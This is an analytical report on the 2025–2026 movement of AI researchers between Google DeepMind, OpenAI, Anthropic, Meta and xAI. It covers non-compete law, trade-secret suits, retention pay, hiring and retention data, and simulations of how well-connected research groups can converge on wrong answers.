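Google lost two of its most famous researchers within a day of each other in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer and co-leader of the Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis for predicting protein structures, chose Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on proteins, decided to follow him.

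Adler and Pritzel would also bring Anthropic experience outside biology. Outlook Business, retelling a Bloomberg report, describes Adler as working on Google's AI coding efforts and Pritzel as working on training models. Arthur Conmy, another Google engineer, also left for Anthropic, to work on safety.

Shortly before Shazeer announced his move, Google reassigned computing power from one of his projects to a DeepMind team in London. It is unclear whether this caused him to leave, but researchers at several companies care about computing power and control over their work as well as pay.

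In August, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean left with three senior colleagues to found a start-up, Discovery Loop. On the same day, Hassabis handed daily control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), five current and former employees gave reasons for the year's departures that included cash offers from rivals, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Some also disliked the shift from open-ended science to improving and selling Gemini.

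Hassabis responded in June that staff move between all the leading laboratories and that Google wins its fair share. Figures from the data company Zeki partly support this, showing that DeepMind was still hiring more researchers and advanced engineers than it lost. But a headcount doesn't measure the full loss when a famous researcher leaves, since that person may take years of experience and several colleagues with them.

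### Non-compete clauses in California and Britain

A researcher in San Francisco can resign from OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday because California's courts don't enforce non-compete clauses and also reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. Under this doctrine, a company in many other places can argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that the person is bound to use its secrets. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California court rejected this argument because it would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains that a company suing in California must instead show that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used a secret.

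In Britain, courts can enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. London-based DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers to clauses lasting six to 12 months while paying their normal salaries. Because of such restrictions, Jumper would probably not start at Anthropic until 2027. The delay makes his knowledge of Google's plans less current, though he keeps what he knows.

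In 2023 the British government planned to cap non-compete clauses at three months, but it didn't enact the plan before the 2024 election, as Lewis Silkin's *Options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) recounts. In November 2025 a new government opened another consultation, with options including a complete ban and a ban only for people earning below a threshold. Global Workplace Insider's *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses* (2025) gives £125,140 a year as a suggested threshold. In February 2026 the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, backed a ban below a threshold and a time limit above it.

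Senior AI researchers are likely to earn more than the pay threshold, so the time limit would matter much more for them. Under a three-month cap, someone who left in June could join a rival in September. But an employer might get around the cap by setting a long notice period and paying a departing researcher to stay at home until the contract ends.

### Whether free movement spreads knowledge

Silicon Valley's success is a common argument for letting workers change jobs freely. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of this argument in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006). They found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Clusters elsewhere in California had rates similar to Silicon Valley's, which suggests that state law has some effect.

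But the same law covers Californians outside the computer industry, and they changed jobs no more often than their counterparts in other states, so the law alone can't explain the difference. It may permit frequent moves in industries where people have another reason to move. Fallick and colleagues propose that in computing, job changes let talent shift quickly to the companies with the best innovations.

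The study is weaker evidence that knowledge spreads than people often assume, because it measured job changes and not what workers did with their knowledge afterwards. Song's research on engineers' patents is better evidence of that. Free movement could also concentrate the field's workers at a few employers if talent shifts towards the companies with the best innovations. A strict non-compete could slow that concentration, but it would also make it harder for a new company to hire anyone with experience.

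### Agreements not to recruit and deals for whole teams

From 2005 to 2007, executives at six California companies sought to keep their staff by making a series of two-company agreements not to cold-call employees, meaning not to approach people who hadn't applied for a job. Apple had agreements with Google, Adobe and Pixar. Google also had one with Intel and promised not to approach Intuit's staff. Google and Apple each kept a list of companies whose employees their recruiters were not to call. The US government sued the six companies in September 2010.

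Workers at these companies could still apply for jobs at the others, but they were less likely to hear about better jobs or learn what a rival would pay. The U.S. Department of Justice objected in *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive Employee Solicitation Agreements* that the agreements covered every kind of job and had no end date, so they went far beyond what any joint project could require. The companies agreed to a settlement that banned them for five years from any agreement that kept them from competing for employees. AI developers that agreed today not to recruit one another's employees would risk a similar case, even if they all thought the bidding had become absurd.

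A company can also acquire a start-up's team without buying the start-up. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Wang and other staff as part of the deal, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs*. In 2024, Google brought back Shazeer, who had left in 2021 to found Character.AI, through a deal to license the start-up's technology. Press reports put that deal at $2.5 billion or $2.7 billion.

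ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence Labs, Continues AI Recruitment* suggests that Meta kept its stake below half to avoid the government scrutiny that a controlling stake might bring. That motive is plausible, but US merger law also covers partial purchases, so regulators could still investigate. The deals are also risky because the people can leave. Shazeer, for example, left Google again about two years after it paid for his return.

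Team deals could be a stronger form of learning by hiring than ordinary recruitment, because a team can keep its habits and its leader, while a single engineer has to persuade new colleagues to work differently. The start-up may still exist legally after the deal, but without the people who made it a serious competitor.

### xAI's trade-secret suits

Where non-competes are void, a company can still sue over trade secret theft. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that he took confidential material about Grok to bring to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that xAI alleges Li admitted this in writing. Li denies wrongdoing, and OpenAI says he never worked there.

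A month later xAI sued OpenAI itself. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had shown that eight employees left for OpenAI around the same time, but not that OpenAI had done anything wrong. xAI then filed a narrower complaint about a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI wanted to learn about reinforcement learning and other training methods Li understood.

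Lin dismissed this version in June without allowing another attempt. She found that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that such questions don't show an attempt to obtain secrets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her reasoning that employers could otherwise face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Its separate case against Li was still open when Reuters reported the June ruling in *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

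The ruling lets people take much of their knowledge to a new employer. A candidate can describe the kinds of problems they solved and show skills they gained at a rival, but can't hand over source code. The limit is less clear for unwritten lessons, such as which training method failed. Apple is testing that limit in its own suit against OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to draw confidential information out of candidates.

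### Bonuses, shares and fairness

OpenAI responded to the raids with retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, about a week's pay on a Meta package of $300 million over four years. It had made bigger counter-offers to a few people whom Sutskever's start-up wanted to hire, with bonuses of more than $2 million and at least $20 million in additional shares.

OpenAI, Google and Meta also let some employees' shares vest faster. Shares traditionally vest, or become the employee's to keep, in stages over about four years. If a recruit receives $8 million in shares and a quarter vests each year, leaving after one year means giving up $6 million, which a rival may have to replace. If all the shares vest in the first year, the rival has nothing to replace. Faster vesting therefore helps a company attract people but gives them less reason to stay afterwards, and it may have contributed to the short stays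 that followed.

Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers. Dario Amodei argued that it would be unfair to pay one engineer far more than equally talented colleagues just because Zuckerberg had picked that person, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*. The policy may well have protected morale, but it was easier for Anthropic than for most companies. Investors valued Anthropic at about $170 billion when Amodei made the remark and $965 billion less than a year later. Shares worth $10 million at the first valuation would have been worth up to $57 million at the second, depending on how many new shares Anthropic issued in between.

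That rise in value makes it hard to tell whether loyalty or money kept people at Anthropic. A source told Axios that Amodei worried about new recruits coming for the money rather than the mission. If they are, Anthropic's success could weaken the selection for shared belief that former employees have described.

### DeepMind's limits on publishing

DeepMind also restricted what its researchers could publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish work that revealed valuable techniques or weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its rules to protect its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

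DeepMind's limits on publishing may have made it harder to recruit. Scientists who want to be known for their work have less reason to join a company that delays publication. One former engineer told Nolan that people hired before 2023 had expected a research laboratory and suddenly had to build products. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that DeepMind's hiring position worsened around the time it tightened the rules. But rivals were also raising pay and DeepMind was shifting towards products, so the timing doesn't show how much the publishing limits affected hiring.

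Limits on publication can't keep much from a rival that hires the right person. A Google researcher in California might have to wait six months to publish a method but could join a competitor next week. The law forbids the researcher to disclose trade secrets there, but much of the researcher's value lies in judgement that no court could easily separate from general skill. In London, the non-compete partly addresses this by delaying the researcher's move for at least as long as the paper's publication.

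### Whether raids make companies more alike or more secretive

Meta's new division is a good case for studying whether recruits bring their former employer's culture with them. Seven of the 11 recruits in Zuckerberg's memo came from OpenAI, and Meta was forming a new group to build its next models, where recruits should find it easier to introduce their own methods. If they brought OpenAI's culture, this group should review research and test models more as OpenAI does than as Meta's older teams do. There is little public evidence on whether that happened. The recruits were mostly experts in building models, so they may have changed how Meta trains its systems without affecting its safety practices.

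Other moves probably mixed company cultures less than headlines suggest. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz returned to a company whose culture they already knew. A recruit who leaves after a month has little time to change anything, but may return with a fairly good idea of what the rival is doing.

The evidence of secrecy is more concrete, but raids are only one possible cause. DeepMind's publishing limits became public before Meta's summer recruiting, and a company that sells AI products has reason to hide its methods even if nobody resigns. xAI's lawsuits, however, were a direct response to departures, and they could make engineers at any company more careful about what they discuss, including safety, with friends at other companies.

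Recruiting raids and publishing limits could make the developers more alike and more closed to outsiders. A rival can hire someone who knows why a model fails, but a university or a small safety organisation usually can't afford to. These outsiders depend on published papers, and DeepMind's limits reportedly made it harder to publish work that exposes a product's weaknesses.

Comparing Google's teams in California and London could show how much knowledge departing staff take to rivals. If they take unpublished practices with them, rivals should adopt the Californian teams' practices soon after someone leaves, but the London teams' practices only after the person's non-compete ends. If rivals adopt both equally quickly, they are probably learning through papers, business partners or conversations between friends.

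## How concentrated hiring is: staff data from 2025 and 2026

The recruiting raids involved a few dozen famous people, which is too few to show how concentrated hiring is. Several datasets cover thousands of workers, mostly using the career histories that people post on LinkedIn and similar sites. None gives comparable results for all five leading developers. The best study of the wider AI labour market leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and most figures on those two companies come from commercial data firms that publish ratios and percentages but rarely the underlying counts.

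### The wider AI labour market

Li and colleagues found that AI hiring became more concentrated at the top companies between 2010 and 2022, but remained less concentrated than other hiring. Their overall figures combine the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. In 2022, hiring was most concentrated in the United States, where the 80% of companies with the fewest AI hires made only 14.6% of the total, compared with 26.2% in Europe and 44.2% in Southeast Asia. Americans who left AI jobs were also more likely to join technology companies than people who left other jobs in the same industry.

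All 23,596 companies in the study are publicly traded. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period and xAI didn't exist yet, so a 2021 move from Google to OpenAI doesn't appear. Of the leading developers' owners, only Alphabet and Meta are included. The researchers also treated each parent company and its subsidiaries as one employer and ignored moves between regions. A move from Google to DeepMind therefore doesn't count, and neither does a move from DeepMind in London to a British bank, because DeepMind's parent is American.

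The study's list of 213 AI keywords picks up many people who couldn't train a language model, because it includes broad terms such as "robot", "semiconductor" and "virtual reality". It also includes "Claude", "Bard" and "Gemini", the names of AI products that came out in 2023, after the study period. In a 2015 job description, "Claude" is more likely to be a colleague's name. Such mistakes are probably rare, and the broad terms matter more.

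Small counts can also make companies look more equal than they are. Companies with AI staff received an average of only 1.65 AI workers a year, compared with about 156 other workers. In Southeast Asia in 2010, for example, the eight companies that received AI workers all received the same number, which gives a Gini coefficient of zero. AI hiring may therefore only appear less concentrated than other hiring.

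### Whether past hiring brings more hiring

A field's workers could gather at a few companies through preferential attachment, in which whoever already has the most gains the most. An engineer might choose a company because many good engineers already work there, which makes it more attractive to the next one. The model that Li and colleagues used raises the number of a company's past hires to a power, and this exponent determines whether an early lead grows.

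Suppose company A has hired 100 people and company B has hired 10, and another 110 workers then choose between them. The table shows the expected result if each company's chance of being chosen stays fixed throughout.

| Exponent | Where Li and colleagues estimated it | New hires at A | New hires at B | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.965 | Non-AI jobs, United States | 99.2 | 10.8 | 9.6 to 1 |
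| 1 | None (proportional hiring) | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| 1.046 | AI jobs, United States | 100.9 | 9.1 | 10.5 to 1 |
| 1.239 | AI jobs, Southeast Asia | 104.0 | 6.0 | 12.8 to 1 |

With an exponent above 1, the leader would eventually take nearly everyone, but at 1.046 this would happen very slowly. Europe's exponent for AI jobs was similar, at 1.035.

The top companies changed more often for AI jobs than for other jobs. Li and colleagues defined each region's core as the top tenth of companies by PageRank, a score that gives more weight to arrivals from central companies. In Europe, 66.9% of the AI core stayed in it from one year to the next, compared with 91.0% of the non-AI core. In Southeast Asia, the figures were 32.0% and 79.8%. Each year, 3.6% of American companies outside the AI core entered it, about three times the rate for the non-AI core.

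Li and colleagues conclude that outsiders can still reach the leading positions. That may be right, but chance would also produce some of the turnover. A company that receives three AI workers one year and one the next could drop out of the core without becoming less attractive. Southeast Asia had by far the smallest network and the most turnover, as one would expect if chance were important.

### Growth and departures at the leading developers

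In August 2026, the British company Zeki Data used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten leading AI developers. It left out managers, interns and non-technical staff, so its figures, which Nolan reported, come closer than most to describing the people who build models.

| Company | Arrivals for each departure | Average yearly growth since 2022 |
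|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not reported |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

Growth inflates these ratios. If a company loses a share d of its staff in a year and still grows by a share g, it has to hire g + d, so its ratio is:

(g + d) / d = 1 + g/d

A company that loses 10% of its staff and grows by 100% scores 11 to 1. If it loses the same 10% but grows by only 10%, it scores 2 to 1, although its staff are no more likely to leave.

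The same formula can also estimate departure rates from growth and the ratio. By this estimate, Anthropic lost about 7% of its researchers and engineers a year and OpenAI lost about 21%. If OpenAI had grown as fast as Anthropic and still lost 21%, its ratio would have been 8.4, compared with Anthropic's 22. So Anthropic's higher ratio seems to come mostly from a lower departure rate rather than faster growth. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025.

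DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. Slower hiring could explain the whole drop, even if people left at the same rate throughout. If 10% of staff left each year, the ratio would fall this far if yearly headcount growth slowed from 110% to 10%. The starting ratio may also be unusually high, because Google merged Google Brain into DeepMind in April 2023 and Zeki may have counted the people who transferred as new arrivals.

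Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the 2021 AlphaFold2 paper on protein structures have left DeepMind. That is a loss of about 11% a year, which is unremarkable for a technology company. Specialists in large language models and multimodal systems made up 19.2% of the past year's leavers and 15.6% of joiners, which Zeki reported as a net loss. But if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost, so their number rose even though their share of the staff may have fallen.

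The destinations of people who left DeepMind are better evidence of a shared talent pool. Over the same 12 months, 60% of them went to three competitors, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa became less concentrated at a single employer. DeepMind made 49% of the region's research and advanced engineering hires in 2022–23 but 18.6% in 2025–26. Mistral and Anthropic gained the most share. Researchers in London or Paris therefore have more employers to choose from than in 2022, even if most of them are direct competitors.

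### How long employees stay

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with its own database of career histories, measured retention directly. It calculated the share of each company's hires from at least two years earlier who were still there at the end of their second year. The last column below converts each figure into the constant yearly loss that would produce it.

| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent yearly loss |
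|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta (the whole company) | 64% | 20% |

Following people from their start dates avoids the distortion that growth causes in ratios of arrivals to departures. SignalFire and Zeki give different figures for how many people leave, which is unsurprising because SignalFire counted all employees and Zeki counted researchers and engineers. But both sets of figures imply that people left OpenAI faster than they left Anthropic.

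Fortune (2025) described the 80% as the retention rate of employees "hired over the last two years", most of whom couldn't yet have reached the end of a second year. SignalFire's figure instead covers people who joined by about the spring of 2023, when Anthropic was small. Meta's raid, the rise in Anthropic's value and most of Anthropic's hiring came later.

The small numbers also limit the comparison. If Anthropic's figure rests on 200 people, chance could easily move it by five percentage points in either direction. Chance could then explain the gap between Anthropic and DeepMind, but probably not the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new. It couldn't separate Meta's AI staff from its other employees, so the 64% is weak evidence about Meta's AI researchers.

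Sherwood News used a different method and described OpenAI's turnover as low. It used data from Live Data Technologies to track 702 people who had signed the November 2023 letter supporting Sam Altman, and found that the vast majority were still at the company the following year. This is consistent with SignalFire's finding, because a company that keeps 67% of its recruits for two years would keep about 82% for one. The signatories were also a selected group, since they had publicly backed the chief executive.

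A third set of figures is harder to believe. In August 2025, Mint's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* reported SignalFire's estimate that Anthropic was hiring engineers 2.68 times as fast as it lost them, compared with 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. By the formula above, a company with Anthropic's ratio that doubled its engineering staff in a year would have lost about 60% of its engineers, which is very hard to reconcile with SignalFire's own retention rate. The ratio may be too low because new employees were slow to update their profiles or because the count included short contracts.

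Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported that Meta came out as "Best in Show" and that Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and too young to assess reliably. Three months earlier, SignalFire had ranked Meta last of the four companies for retention. A company that hires enough people can do well on the measure Semafor reported despite low retention.

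### Moves from OpenAI and DeepMind to Anthropic

SignalFire's most repeated finding is that eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who went the other way. The ratio for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire acknowledged that some imbalance was natural between a young company and a larger, older one, but it didn't estimate how much.

Zeki's figures make a rough estimate possible. If engineers had no preference, moves from A to B would be proportional to A's staff times B's hires. Write N for a company's staff and r for its yearly hires as a share of that staff. The expected ratio of moves is then:

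(N_A × r_B × N_B) / (N_B × r_A × N_A) = r_B / r_A

The staff numbers cancel out, leaving only the two hiring rates. Anthropic's hiring rate is about 159% a year, which is growth of 152% plus departures of 7%. OpenAI's is about 118%. DeepMind's is about 39%, using SignalFire's departure rate.

| Moves to Anthropic from | Expected with no preference | Reported by SignalFire |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.3 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
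| Google DeepMind | About 4 to 1 | Nearly 11 to 1 |

Faster hiring therefore explains little of the imbalance with OpenAI but a good part of the larger imbalance with DeepMind. The exact results are only rough, because the two firms covered different jobs and periods.

Factors other than preference explain part of the remaining gap. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and knew whom to recruit there. Recent hires at a fast-growing company also have the most unvested shares to lose, and at Anthropic's average growth rate, about six in ten employees at the end of a year would have joined that year. That would keep departures from Anthropic low for a while even if its staff were no happier than anyone else's.

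SignalFire credited Anthropic's culture, its researchers' autonomy and the popularity of Claude among developers, but did not test these explanations. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, thought that salary, mission and culture all influence engineers' choices, but that to some degree people also want to work for whichever company has the best model at the time. If he is right, part of the flow could reverse when another company takes the lead. Zeki's 2026 figures show no sign of a reversal at DeepMind yet, as Anthropic is still the main destination for people leaving it.

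### The growing share of staff outside research

SignalFire (2026) compared the mix of jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Cohere with that at 12 large technology companies. It didn't update the previous report's retention rates or flows. The six AI developers' proportions of sales, marketing and design staff now look much like those of the older companies. Recruiting and human resources made up 9.2% of the developers' staff, finance 5.1% and legal work 2.3%, all higher than at the older companies.

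OpenAI and Anthropic also had about 800 engineers between them working inside customers' businesses in mid-November 2026, most of whom had joined within the previous year, according to a Barron's analysis in Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*. Nearly half of both companies' open sales jobs were outside the United States when Epoch AI examined their advertisements.

In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, the developers are becoming more like other technology companies, but business needs are a more obvious reason than shared training. Any company that sells software to large businesses needs salespeople and lawyers, and a fast-growing one needs recruiters.

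The change matters more for interpreting figures on where staff come from. If a developer has 400 researchers, half of them from Google, and 100 other employees, a tenth of them from Google, then 42% of its staff came from Google. If it grows to 1,000 researchers and 1,500 others, with the same proportions in each group, Google's share of the whole company falls to 26%, even though its share of the researchers is still half. A company-wide figure can therefore understate how concentrated hiring is among the people who train and test models.

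### Previous employers

Most available figures on previous employers are for OpenAI. Roughly a quarter of its hires in the three years to early 2026 came from Google, and nearly half came from Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft combined, according to a summary of Business Insider's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*. OpenAI grew from around 1,000 employees to more than 4,000 after it released ChatGPT, and a quarter of that growth alone would be about 750 people from Google. TalentProfile's *OpenAI Talent Pipeline 2026* (2026) identifies the data provider as Live Data Technologies, which also traced the signatories of the Altman letter.

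Google employs a large share of the people an AI developer would want, so it is less surprising that a quarter came from there. Quartz's *The non-tech companies snapping up PhDs from America’s elite AI programs* reports data from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on 1,126 people who had graduated since 2014 from the top 20 American doctoral programmes in AI and then joined a listed company. Alphabet had hired 290 of them, or 26%. Of those, 220 worked at Google and only 24 at DeepMind.

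OpenAI's share of recruits from Google is thus about what random hiring from that group would produce. The comparison is crude because the Georgetown data are several years older and exclude graduates who went to universities or private start-ups, which makes Alphabet's share look larger. OpenAI also hires many people without doctorates. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the concentration happened earlier, when Google gathered the field's specialists, and that OpenAI may have no special preference for Google's staff.

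Anthropic seems to recruit from similar places, although the evidence is less exact. SignalFire named Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Stripe as the AI developers' main sources outside the sector, and thought Anthropic had been especially successful at hiring senior people from them. In *Google Is the Training Ground for Other AI Companies*, Pasricha reviewed the careers of leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere and found that Google came up repeatedly, especially its Brain and DeepMind teams. Leaders influence a company's habits more than most employees do, so their backgrounds may matter more than the company-wide average.

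Older technology companies are training fewer newcomers: according to SignalFire's 2026 count, 12 of the largest were hiring about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019. If the leading developers keep recruiting from these companies, their candidates will include fewer people in their twenties and more who learned their working habits at the same employers before 2023. This is conjecture, since the developers could also train graduates themselves.

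### Universities

OpenAI's staff come disproportionately from a few American universities, but nobody has measured precisely by how much. A summary of Business Insider's *New ranking* puts Stanford first by a wide margin, followed by Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. The ranking began as a chart on X that was based on online profiles, and it doesn't cover all of OpenAI's staff.

Mortensen (2024), writing for a marketing software company, published actual counts, but how concentrated hiring looks depends a lot on the total used as the denominator. His percentages imply a total of about 1,480 people, while his breakdown of the same workforce by type of job implies about 3,500. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees at the time. Either people appear under several jobs, or the profiles include many people who don't work at OpenAI.

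| University | People | As published | Share of 1,700 | Share of 3,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 192 | 13.0% | 11.3% | 5.5% |
| Berkeley | 167 | 11.3% | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| MIT | 107 | 7.2% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Carnegie Mellon | 89 | 6.0% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| Harvard | 71 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| All five | 626 | 42% | 37% | 18% |

Even these totals may be too high, because someone with degrees from both Stanford and Berkeley could count twice.

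University hiring is a useful baseline because it is also known to be concentrated. *Quantifying Hierarchy and Dynamics in US Faculty Hiring and Retention* (Wapman et al., 2022) covers nearly 300,000 professors at American universities that award doctorates. About a fifth of universities had trained 80% of the professors with American doctorates, and five had trained about one in eight. OpenAI's top five universities account for 1.4 to 3.4 times that share, depending on the denominator.

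OpenAI probably draws on a narrower set of universities than American academia does. But Wapman and colleagues covered all subjects, and fewer universities are strong in computing. They also counted only where professors earned their doctorates, while OpenAI's figures mix first degrees with later ones. A fair test would compare each university's share of the doctorates held by OpenAI's researchers with its share of all computer science doctorates. If Stanford awarded 3% of all computer science doctorates but 12% of those held by OpenAI's researchers, for example, OpenAI would be hiring Stanford's doctoral graduates at four times the expected rate.

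Location explains some of the pattern. Electronic Specifier's *Location rather than prestige driving big tech hiring* describes an analysis in which large technology companies hired many people from nearby universities, although hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic was more concentrated on a small group of research universities. Mortensen's counts fit both findings. Stanford, Berkeley, UCLA, the University of Southern California and Caltech account for 49% of the people from his top 15 universities. UCLA and Southern California also rank above Princeton, which is hard to explain by prestige alone. Google DeepMind would be a good test because it is based in London, so its list should look quite different if location matters most.

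Rankings also depend on which workers and degrees they cover. Carnegie Mellon came first, ahead of Stanford, in a study that counted only the first degrees of more than 70,000 entry-level engineers and IT staff at 12 companies, which the World Economic Forum (2022) republished. *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* (Sánchez Baquedano, 2025) gives another ranking for OpenAI, with an all-American top ten, whereas Mortensen had Oxford in tenth place, with two more people than Caltech.

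University prestige may matter less in the wider AI industry than it once did. SignalFire's *Hire from these 9 AI-vy League companies, not Ivy League schools* reports that the share of AI hires with doctorates or degrees from top universities has fallen significantly since 2015. It recommends recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and seven other AI companies instead, which would also be a narrow source of hires.

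### What each source establishes

The table leaves out rankings that have no usable counts. The figures on departures and previous employers are more informative than those on universities. xAI barely appears in any of these figures.

| Source | Whom it covers | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Listed companies in three regions, 2010–2022 | AI arrivals became more concentrated at the top companies | Leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI; small yearly counts |
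| Zeki Data, in Nolan | 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, to August 2026 | Three rivals took 60% of DeepMind's recent leavers; Anthropic grew fastest of the developers with reported rates | Growth inflates the ratios |
| SignalFire, 2025 | All staff with online profiles | Recruits stayed longer at Anthropic and DeepMind than at OpenAI; most moves between rivals favoured Anthropic | Early recruits only; no counts; no xAI or separate Meta AI figures |
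| SignalFire, 2026 | All staff at six AI developers | The developers' job mix now resembles that of large technology companies | Nothing on where staff came from |
| Business Insider | OpenAI's hires over about three years | About a quarter came from Google and nearly half from four companies | Mixes researchers with other staff |
| Quartz | 1,126 graduates of top AI doctoral programmes | Alphabet had already gathered 26% of those who joined listed companies | Several years old; excludes private companies and universities |
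| Mortensen | OpenAI staff with online profiles, 2024 | Five universities account for roughly 18% to 42% of staff | Inconsistent totals; possible double counting |

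## Agreement and disagreement among the companies' staff, 2025–2026

People who trained together, worked for the same employers and still talk to one another may come to agree on things that nobody has properly checked. Philosophers of science have studied this risk with computer simulations. In some, researchers who share all their results settle on the wrong answer more often than researchers who share only some.

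### How a well-connected group can go wrong

The philosopher Kevin Zollman published the best-known of these simulations in 2007 and extended it in 2010. In the simulation, researchers choose between an old method, which everyone knows works half the time, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Those who think the new method is probably better try it, share the results with the people they are connected to, and revise their beliefs. Those who doubt it use the old method and learn about the new one only from others' results. If everyone gives up on the new method at the same time, nobody produces more evidence about it, even if it is better.

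Suppose the new method works 60% of the time, but four researchers know only that the figure is either 60% or 40%. Each starts 75% confident that it is 60%, which is odds of 3 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each success they hear of multiplies those odds by 60/40, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Each researcher tries the method ten times, and together they get 18 successes instead of the expected 24. They would get 18 or fewer about 4% of the time.

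| Researcher | Successes in ten tries | Confidence if all four share results | Confidence if they stand in a line and hear only from neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 37% | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 37% | 10% |
| 3 | 5 | 37% | 87% |
| 4 | 7 | 37% | 94% |

When all four share their results, they all drop below 50% and abandon the better method for good. In the line, researchers 3 and 4 have heard of more successes than failures, so they keep using it. Their later results will probably persuade researcher 2 to return to it, and researcher 2 can then persuade researcher 1.

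A similar thing happened in medicine after a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the human stomach. Most doctors dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, but the study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. The idea took about 30 years to recover.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the advantage of sparse networks is fragile. In Zollman's version, the new method succeeded 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. With ten researchers, raising the new method's success rate to 51% shrank the advantage to less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% it disappeared. It also shrank with more researchers or more data per round. With 100 researchers, the fully connected group found the right answer in 99.12% of runs and took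 20 rounds on average. Researchers arranged in a ring always found it, but took 1,977 rounds. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years would accept that small loss of accuracy to get an answer sooner.

In a later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that diversity of opinion matters mainly when the problem is hard. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which groups solved difficult search problems better when members knew less about each other's attempts. AI safety in 2018 looked like a hard case, with few researchers, small experiments and no easy way to tell a good method from a bad one. The field has since grown a great deal, which should make this kind of mistake less likely, but nobody knows which simulation settings correspond to a real field.

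The simulation also deals with who talks to whom, whereas shared training affects what people believe before they talk. If all four researchers had started only 45% confident in the new method, none would have tried it, however they were connected. A credential network could therefore do more damage by giving everyone the same initial doubts than by helping them share results.

### The criticism that safety research is insular

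Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, belongs to the same circle of donors, has published an essay against close ties. It argues that researchers who live, work and socialise together in the Bay Area and London can mistake groupthink for truth. The essay focuses more on which research newcomers go on to choose than on how the community recruits and teaches them, which Ahmed and colleagues had already described.

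The main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a model performs. Chris Olah pursued this research at Google, OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he leads it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic funders. University researchers in language processing complained that newcomers ignored their conferences and reinvented their methods. Two of them, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, joked in a 2024 paper that students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza.

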